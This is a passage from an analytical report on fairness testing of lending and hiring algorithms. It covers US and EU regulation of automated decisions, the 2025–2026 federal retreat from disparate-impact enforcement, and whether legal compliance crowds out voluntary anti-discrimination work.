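A lender that finds a fairer model is not obliged to use it. In most of the accounts, the fair-lending unit only gave advice. An executive could decide that the fairer model was not worth its cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. One lawyer did not think regulators expected a bank to make unprofitable decisions.

The people who judged an alternative model's performance were also often strict. One vendor described modellers who rejected an alternative because it scored 0.49, compared with 0.50 for the original, on a standard measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. Several companies accepted no loss of performance. The acceptable loss varied so much because the staff responsible for accuracy and the staff responsible for fairness usually had to negotiate it case by case.

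If the lender keeps its original model, staff typically write a memo for regulators explaining the business reason. They list the model's variables and test results, any alternatives they found, and why the lender did not adopt them. Some lenders justified a disparity by pointing to lost profit or to other lenders' use of similar models. Others argued that their model's predictions matched each group's past default rates. The law allows a lender to justify a disparity by business need, so a lender that documents its reasons thoroughly can comply even if nothing changes for borrowers.

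Staff who wanted more than a memo had to rely on persuasion. One lawyer asked colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing.

### What the law requires outside New York City

New York City's law, which requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring tools, remains unusual. Other places have mostly chosen to inform applicants or to make organisations liable for discriminatory results:

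| Place | What the law does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Requires notice of automated decisions, explanations of unfavourable ones and a way to correct wrong data | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California, privacy rules | Require notice, access to information, and either an opt-out or a human appeal | Take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California, employment rules | Make evidence of bias testing, or its absence, relevant in discrimination claims | In force since October 2025 |
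| Illinois | Forbids employers to use AI with a discriminatory effect, and requires them to tell workers when they use it | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New Jersey | Sets out liability for disparate impact | Lenders asked a court in September 2026 to block the rule |
| EU | Requires developers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias and reduce it | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

Colorado came closest to imposing a general duty to prevent discrimination by software. Its 2024 law would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law dropped this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also dropped the duty to report discrimination, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

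The new law still gives firms some reason to test. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that developers and the organisations using their software cannot use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims. Goodwin expects companies to adopt recognised standards to show that they took reasonable care.

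Enforcement may be light at first. Colorado's rules were still in draft in October. The attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber, which represents businesses, complained that this promise would not bind later decisions and wanted a delay of at least a year.

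California's privacy rules indirectly encourage employers to test hiring tools for fairness. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business need not offer applicants an opt-out or an appeal if it uses a tool solely to assess their ability to do a job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer would need some evidence to rely on this exemption, and a fairness test could provide it. But the rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, and only when software substantially replaces human judgement. They don't apply if a recruiter understands the software's output, considers other information and can overrule it. Colorado's law has no size threshold and covers any tool whose output has more than a trivial influence on the decision.

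Illinois and New Jersey rely on liability instead of requiring employers to calculate an impact ratio, but an employer that has never calculated one can't know whether it is breaking the law. The AI Law Tracker, a website that follows state legislation, lists the Illinois law as in effect since the start of 2026.

The Mortgage Bankers Association is challenging New Jersey's disparate-impact rule in federal court. It argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The same unsettled tension between disparate impact and disparate treatment leads lenders to hide group data from their modellers.

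### The US retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has been weakening the motive that lenders described. On 23 April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by NCLC, a consumer-rights organisation that opposes the change, describes the order as directing agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement.

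The CFPB changed its examinations before it changed its rules. Black and colleagues report that the agency announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases on statistical evidence alone, which effectively ended disparate impact reviews. In spring 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. A model that never uses race but approves far fewer Black applicants would rarely produce such evidence.

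The CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B in July 2026. It said in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the amendments clarified what the statute requires. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed it.

The same rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted special-purpose credit programmes, through which lenders offer credit to groups that have had trouble getting it. Lenders therefore have less reason to look for disparities and fewer ways to address them directly.

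Weaker supervision could change the executive's decision about a fairer model. Suppose the fairer model would reduce a lender's profit by $2 million a year, while a finding of unlawful discrimination would cost $40 million. If the executive puts the chance of such a finding at 10% a year, the expected cost of keeping the original model is $4 million a year, so the fairer model is cheaper. If examiners stop looking and the chance falls to 1%, the expected cost falls to $400,000, and the original is cheaper by $1.6 million a year, even though the borrowers and both models are the same.

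Lenders still have reasons to test for discrimination, because a regulator cannot change the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or how courts read it. Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a legal blog, advises lenders to keep analysing disparate impact because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and state laws. Federal policy could also change again within the five years people have to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

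Opponents are trying to reverse the rule in court. The civil-rights organisation National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second such case.

No published study shows whether lenders have cut back their testing since the retreat began. Black and colleagues did their interviews before the CFPB finalised its rule. If their interviewees were right about examinations, lenders will probably test less when lawsuits are the only pressure on them, particularly for car loans and credit cards, which the Fair Housing Act does not cover.

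### When a recorded disparity becomes evidence

An organisation that measures its outcomes creates a record that someone could use against it. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could increase a firm's legal risk.

If the invented employer with an impact ratio of 0.67 has never calculated that ratio, a rejected applicant who sues has to obtain the hiring records and pay an expert to analyse them. If the employer has an internal report of the ratio, the applicant's lawyer can ask for it during the case, and it will support the first step of a disparate-impact claim. A list of alternative models that the employer rejected could support the last step. The report would also show that the employer knew about the disparity and kept its rule.

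The risk is greatest for an employer that tests and then does nothing. If it drops the unjustified penalty for career gaps and the ratio rises to 0.82, the same records show that it found a problem and acted. Applicants rejected before the change could still use the old figure. But skipping the test would not have fully protected the employer either, because an expert could calculate the 0.67 from its hiring records.

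Fear of litigation favours practices that produce no figures. Blinding produces no comparison between groups, and deleting demographic data makes a comparison difficult. An audit produces at least one ratio, and a search for alternatives may produce hundreds. New York requires employers to publish the audit ratio but gives them no protection from lawsuits. The surveys of developers and product managers did not cover fear of litigation, so its importance relative to cost and skills is unknown.

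Some organisations ask their lawyers to commission the tests, hoping that legal privilege will keep the results confidential. But an employer can't easily use confidential results to show customers or a court that it took care.

The law can also protect testing directly. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can keep the results of a voluntary self-test out of a lawsuit if it corrects any likely violation the test reveals. The protection covers only tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers, and not statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is how lenders usually find a disparity in a scoring model.

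California's employment rules make an employer's efforts to prevent bias relevant to a discrimination claim, including how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. The rules do not keep test results secret. An employer can present its testing and any corrections to its tool in its defence, but may have to explain why if it never tested.

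## The argument that compliance crowds out fairness work

Some critics argue that legal duties can leave job applicants and borrowers worse off. On this view, a firm spends its money and attention on whatever the law requires, such as anonymising data or publishing an audit, and does less of the testing and correction that would have reduced discrimination more. Economists use the term "crowding out" when one activity reduces another in this way.

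The argument has four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. Organisations use compliance-driven methods more often than proactive ones.
2. They adopt those methods because of legal duties.
3. Adopting them reduces the other fairness work that organisations do.
4. The lost work would have reduced discrimination more than the compliance work does.

A law can be useless without crowding out fairness work. If a firm publishes a worthless audit but would otherwise have done nothing, it has wasted some money without displacing any such work.

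### Which practices count as compliance

"Compliance-driven" describes a firm's motive, and firms adopt every one of these practices both with and without a legal push:

| Practice | Because of a law | Without a specific legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy anonymisation | European firms reducing the personal data they hold under the GDPR | Airbnb coarsening its records before measuring discrimination |
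| Blinding | US lenders, who may not ask most applicants their race | Helsinki hiding applicants' names from managers |
| Bias audit | New York employers publishing impact ratios | Pymetrics paying university researchers to examine its software |
| Testing and correction | US lenders comparing models before an examination | LinkedIn reordering its lists of candidates |

American lenders test for fairness more regularly than other firms, mainly because regulators examine them. Yet the argument usually treats testing as proactive, and anonymisation and audits as compliance.

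The surveys support only a narrower claim. Malik and colleagues compared answers to different questions. The product managers surveyed by Smith and colleagues protected privacy more often than they tested for bias, but they reported audits slightly less often than bias tests, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

### Whether the law is the reason

The best evidence on why organisations do fairness work comes from lending. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Laws such as the GDPR have similarly prompted privacy work.

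Some organisations audit for reasons other than compliance. *Auditing Work* found 19 audits connected with New York's law before the study's interviews began. Five of them came from software vendors, which the law does not bind. The vendors presumably wanted to reassure customers.

The motives people report to researchers also need some caution. According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners often cite regulatory risk to persuade managers to fund work they already want to do, so an engineer who says "we test because of the regulator" may be repeating the argument used to get the funding.

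Evidence that firms do fairness work only under legal pressure weakens the crowding-out argument, because the law can displace only work that firms would have done voluntarily. A lender that tests only because examiners expect it would not have tested without them, so the law has added to its fairness work.

The argument could still hold for some firms. For example, a technology company with an active fairness team might do less voluntary testing once a new law takes effect, while a retailer that had never done any would have none to cut.

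### How compliance could displace other work

There are several ways in which this might happen, and the evidence for them differs in kind:

| Mechanism | How it would reduce fairness work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Staff preparing an audit have less time to look for causes | Complaints about resources in interviews |
| Belief that the problem is solved | Managers stop looking once they have taken the required step | Interview remarks, and experiments on diversity policies |
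| Discarded data | A firm that deletes group labels cannot compare groups | Interviews and survey answers |
| Fear of creating evidence | A firm avoids calculating figures that a claimant could use | A lawyer's account |
| Avoiding the law's scope | A firm drops or redescribes a tool so that the law does not apply | Statements by New York employers |
| Lost goodwill | People who acted from conviction do less once the work is compulsory | Experiments in other settings |

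Nobody has measured how much fairness work any of these displaces.

Suppose a firm has one analyst who spends 1,600 hours a year looking for unfair criteria in its hiring tools, and a new law requires an audit that takes 200 hours to prepare. If the firm hires nobody, the analyst has 1,400 hours left for the original work, a loss of one-eighth. If the law persuades the firm to hire a second analyst, the two have 3,000 hours left for it. The audit cannot crowd out fairness work at a firm that was not doing any.

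Practitioners do describe tight budgets. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which product teams set the deadlines, so the people checking for bias had time only for a superficial look. But the time pressure there came from product development, not compliance. In New York, some clients asked their auditors whether the audit was a good use of resources, while others bought more than the law required. Several of the auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* also sold ethics training or help with managing data, and two said that this work paid better than audits. That suggests some budgets grew, though auditors have an interest in saying so.

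Discarding demographic data is the most direct form of displacement, because a firm cannot recover the labels if it changes its mind. One auditor described clients who did not collect data on ethnicity or sex because it was sensitive, and who then claimed that they could not be biased. A duty to test can also discourage firms from collecting data. Black and colleagues note that US lending law explicitly requires lenders to test for discrimination when they collect demographic data, which may be one reason lenders are reluctant to collect any. This harm comes from particular rules about data, and lawmakers can reduce it by writing exceptions, as the UK and the EU have done.

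A firm's fear of creating evidence against itself comes from its liability for discrimination, so the fear would remain even if lawmakers repealed every audit requirement. Requiring firms to publish audit results increases that fear, because claimants can then read the figures without suing first.

Avoiding a law's scope is easier to observe, since most of the New York employers that answered researchers' emails said the law did not cover them. Their replies show that they avoided the audit, but not that they did less other fairness work. They may do less, though, because an employer that claims its software has little influence on hiring has a reason not to study how closely recruiters follow it.

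If compliance work displaced fairness work, people who did one should be less likely to do the other. A rough check of Smith and colleagues' figures suggests the opposite. Their list contained eight practices, from protecting privacy to testing for bias. If the practices were unrelated, about 4% of respondents would have done none of them, a figure found by multiplying together the shares who had not done each one. Displacement would have made that share lower still, but 19.8% had done none. The practices therefore cluster, with some people doing several and others doing nothing.

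The clustering probably reflects differences between workplaces and jobs. A company could do more of everything than its rivals and still test less than it would have without its privacy duties. The check therefore makes widespread displacement less likely but cannot rule it out.

### Symbolic compliance

The best-developed theory behind the argument comes from Lauren Edelman, a sociologist who studied how American employers responded to civil-rights law. Symbolic compliance means adopting structures that signal obedience to a law without changing the outcomes it targets. In her account, it develops in steps:

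1. Lawmakers pass an ambiguous law. As Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a guide to her work, explains, the Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination without clearly defining it, so organisations had to work out what compliance meant.
2. Organisations create visible structures, such as anti-harassment policies and grievance procedures.
3. People inside organisations come to treat the structures as proof of compliance.
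4. Judges do the same, and accept a structure without asking whether it works.

The law then comes to mean whatever organisations have already chosen to do, which Edelman called legal endogeneity.

Court records support the last step. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) traced how judges came to see such structures as signs of compliance. According to *Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013), the study covered more than 1,000 federal civil-rights decisions over 35 years and found that judges deferred to the structures increasingly often. The Supreme Court moved in the same direction in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), which lets an employer defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it took reasonable care and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure.

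*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* analysed a representative sample of federal opinions from the first 35 years after the 1964 Act. Employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the presence of a compliance structure without examining it. Some of those employers may have deserved to win, because a firm with a working complaints procedure may well discriminate less.

Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, applied the theory to privacy. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he used interviews with engineers, privacy staff and vendors to argue that people mistake training, audits and paper trails for adherence to privacy law. In *Industry Unbound*, he describes how large companies and many smaller ones have spent millions of dollars on privacy and hired thousands of privacy professionals.

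Deng and colleagues think something similar may already be happening in responsible AI, where companies are setting up committees and review procedures that may not affect their products. A clear example is some lenders' searches for fairer models, which staff described as a performance for the regulator.

However, the claim that compliance is symbolic differs from the claim that it crowds out fairness work. Edelman and Waldman explain why required work can fail to change anything, but they do not show that firms would have done better work without the requirement. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) summarises Edelman's theory as describing practices that appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it. A firm that adopts such practices might otherwise have done nothing.

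### Whether a visible policy makes people stop looking

A firm's managers might do less about discrimination because a policy or an audit convinces them that the problem is solved. Kaiser and colleagues ran six experiments on a related idea, that diversity policies and training make a company look fair to white people and men even when it treats other groups badly.

In one experiment, 66 white American men read about an invented company. Half read that its managers had to take a course called "Fostering Women's Success", and the other half that the course was called "Fostering Employee Success". All of them then saw a list of 20 male and 20 female applicants, in which each man had exactly the same qualifications as one of the women. The company had shortlisted seven of the men and three of the women, so the selection rate was 35% for men and 15% for women, an impact ratio of 0.43.

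| Judgement, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Women's course | General course |
|---|---|---|
| The company's procedures are fair to women | 5.65 | 5.05 |
| Would side with women who sued over hiring | 2.57 | 3.23 |

Both groups remembered the shortlist equally well, so the course title did not distract anyone from the numbers. The men who read about the women's course seemed to interpret the same numbers more favourably. The difference in support for a lawsuit was barely statistically significant, and the sample was small.

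In another experiment, 243 white adults read either a company's diversity statement or a general mission statement, and some also saw the company's promotion figures. The diversity statement raised the company's fairness score from 4.33 to 4.63. Participants who saw equal promotion rates for white and minority staff gave it 5.25, and those who saw rates of 28% and 10% gave it 3.88. The promotion figures therefore affected the score much more than the statement did. Among participants who saw the unequal figures, the statement's effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

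Women can respond in a similar way, as Brady, Kaiser and colleagues (2015) found in *It's fair for us*.

These experiments relate to the argument about compliance only by analogy. The participants were outsiders judging an invented company, and they did not have to decide whether to pay for more testing. The experiments also did not use a bias audit. A published audit could mislead people in the same way as a diversity statement, or its impact ratios could make people less trusting, as the promotion figures did.

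A few interviews about fairness work describe something closer to crowding out. An engineer at one lender told Black and colleagues that the compliance team defended its methods as good enough. In the engineer's view, people who insist that they already do everything the law requires cannot improve their procedures. Meeting the legal standard seems to have discouraged further improvement at that firm, but the team, its methods and the dispute existed because of the law.

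### Whether a duty weakens goodwill

Compulsion can also change people's reasons for acting, an effect economists call motivation crowding. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described an experiment at ten day-care centres in Israel, where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The researchers suggested that parents had felt an obligation to the staff, but began to see lateness as a service they could buy.

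New York's fines might work the same way for an employer that treats them as the price of keeping a bad audit private. But the parents felt a personal obligation that the fine could weaken, and most firms probably don't feel one about bias testing.

Crowding out is more plausible among individual employees, because in the early years the people who tested for bias often did so out of personal interest. They may lose the chance if their employer hands the task to a compliance department.

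Research on prejudice is somewhat more relevant. Kaiser and colleagues cite studies in which pressure to support diversity made people who resented the pressure less supportive and more prejudiced. They also cite a study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly of more than 700 American organisations over 30 years. In that study, most diversity programmes were unrelated to later changes in the share of Black managers, and racial diversity declined after training meant to reduce managers' bias.

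Kalev and colleagues also reported the broadest gains where employers made a committee or a member of staff responsible for diversity. In *Mixed signals*, Dover, Kaiser and Major (2019) likewise advise employers to build accountability into their programmes. So the evidence does not show that external pressure always backfires. Employers seem to gain more when someone has to answer for the results.

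### Work that exists because of regulation

Other research, including Edelman's own early work, supports the opposite view, that legal duties create fairness work. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), she used records of personnel practices in 52 organisations to trace the spread of due process, meaning procedures that let employees challenge decisions. She found that the civil-rights laws of the 1960s had made arbitrary treatment of staff look illegitimate, and that this pressure helped the procedures spread. Some of them may have been symbolic, but employers had added them to their existing practices.

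Work on fairness in AI also grew as regulation approached. Regular testing has spread since 2023, and Deng and colleagues describe a study based on interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Many papers found that companies wrote policies, created jobs and set aside money because they expected rules that no one was yet enforcing.

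Regulation is only one possible cause of that growth. Generative AI became widely known in the same years, and free fairness software became easier to use. If expected rules caused much of the growth, the EU's postponement and Colorado's retreat should have slowed it.

Legal pressure does not always produce serious fairness work. Deng and colleagues describe studies of finance, healthcare and human resources in which organisations formally required fairness testing but seldom assigned anyone with the expertise to do it, and testing stayed improvised despite the law.

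The research is poorly suited to settling whether compliance crowds out fairness work. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants each, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show that a compliance officer feels overworked, but not what the firm would have done without the law. To estimate that, a researcher could follow similar employers, some covered by a law and some not, and record the hours they spend on fairness work that it does not require. If monthly hours fell from 100 to 90 at the covered employers and rose from 100 to 120 at the others, the estimated displacement would be 30 hours a month, three times the fall at the covered employers.

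### Whether the lost work would have helped more

Even if compliance displaces some voluntary testing, the law can still reduce discrimination overall. Suppose that 30% of the firms that a law covers were testing voluntarily, and that half of them stop when it takes effect. Let b be the average reduction in discrimination from voluntary testing at one firm, and c the average reduction from the compliance work that every firm now does. The average change per firm is

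c − (0.3 × 0.5 × b) = c − 0.15b

The law does net harm only if the compliance work is less than 15% as effective as the testing it displaced. The result therefore depends heavily on how many firms were testing before the law.

An audit that nobody acts on does not reduce discrimination, so it makes things worse if it displaces any useful fairness work. Where the required work is itself testing, as in lending, it could be nearly as effective as the work it displaces, and the law would then almost certainly do more good than harm. Estimates of how much the displaced work reduces discrimination are also missing, because hardly any researchers have tracked whether corrections change who gets hired or given a loan.

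Voluntary fairness work can also be symbolic. Deng and colleagues cite research on companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, or acted only where ethics matched their business interests. For firms like these, the argument overstates what the law displaced.

### Documents and examinations

Some laws require a firm to produce a document, as New York's audit law does. Others are enforced by officials who regularly check what the firm is doing, as US lending law was until regulators began to withdraw in 2025.

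| | Published document | Repeated examination |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm must show | An audit that meets a format | Its models, test results and reasons for keeping them |
| When officials look | Mostly after a complaint | Regularly, with or without suspicion |
| Who sees a bad result | Anyone, including claimants | Mainly the examiners |
| Cheapest way to comply | Claim an exemption, or publish and change nothing | Do whatever satisfied the last examiner |

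Errors in a compliance document can go unnoticed if nobody compares it with what the firm does. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* made that comparison for more than 2,500 apps in the Spanish Google Play store, to see how they responded when the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield in 2020. Companies had used that arrangement to send Europeans' personal data to the United States. The study found that the apps' privacy policies did not match the data they actually sent abroad. Researchers and regulators who relied on the policies would have underestimated how many firms were breaking the rules. Audits of hiring tools have a similar weakness, because auditors depend on data that the employer or vendor selects.

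Examination also partly solves the problem that testing creates evidence that could be used against a firm. Lending examinations are confidential, which Black and colleagues suggest lets firms and regulators share information more candidly. But outsiders cannot see what regulators accept, so weak methods that suit the industry can survive for years.

Given this difference, firms under a document rule can be expected to do the minimum needed to produce the document, and those with bad results to be the keenest to find an exemption. Firms that are examined can be expected to employ permanent staff and to improve their testing until it reaches the level that examiners accept. Research on New York's employers and on lenders fits these predictions. But the two cases also differ in other ways. For example, lenders have had about 50 years to adapt, and New York's employers have had three.

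Some lenders wanted regulators to specify how much accuracy a fairer model could lose, but Black and colleagues warn that also prescribing the methods might have left no room to try better ones. Rules that require documents can adopt some features of examinations without prescribing methods. For example, Deng and colleagues suggest requiring organisations to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. Under such a rule, a New York employer with a ratio of 0.67 would have to publish what it did in response.

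Examination is usually easier to end than a document rule. An agency can stop examining lenders for disparate impact by issuing a memo, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did, whereas New York's duty to publish lasts until the city council changes the law.

That withdrawal is the clearest available test of the crowding-out argument. If compliance was displacing better work, lenders that no longer face these examinations would probably spend some of the freed time on more ambitious searches for fairer models. If lenders did fairness work because of the examinations, they would probably cut staff, test fewer models and accept larger disparities. Researchers would need lenders' staffing and testing records from before and after 2025 to tell which happened.
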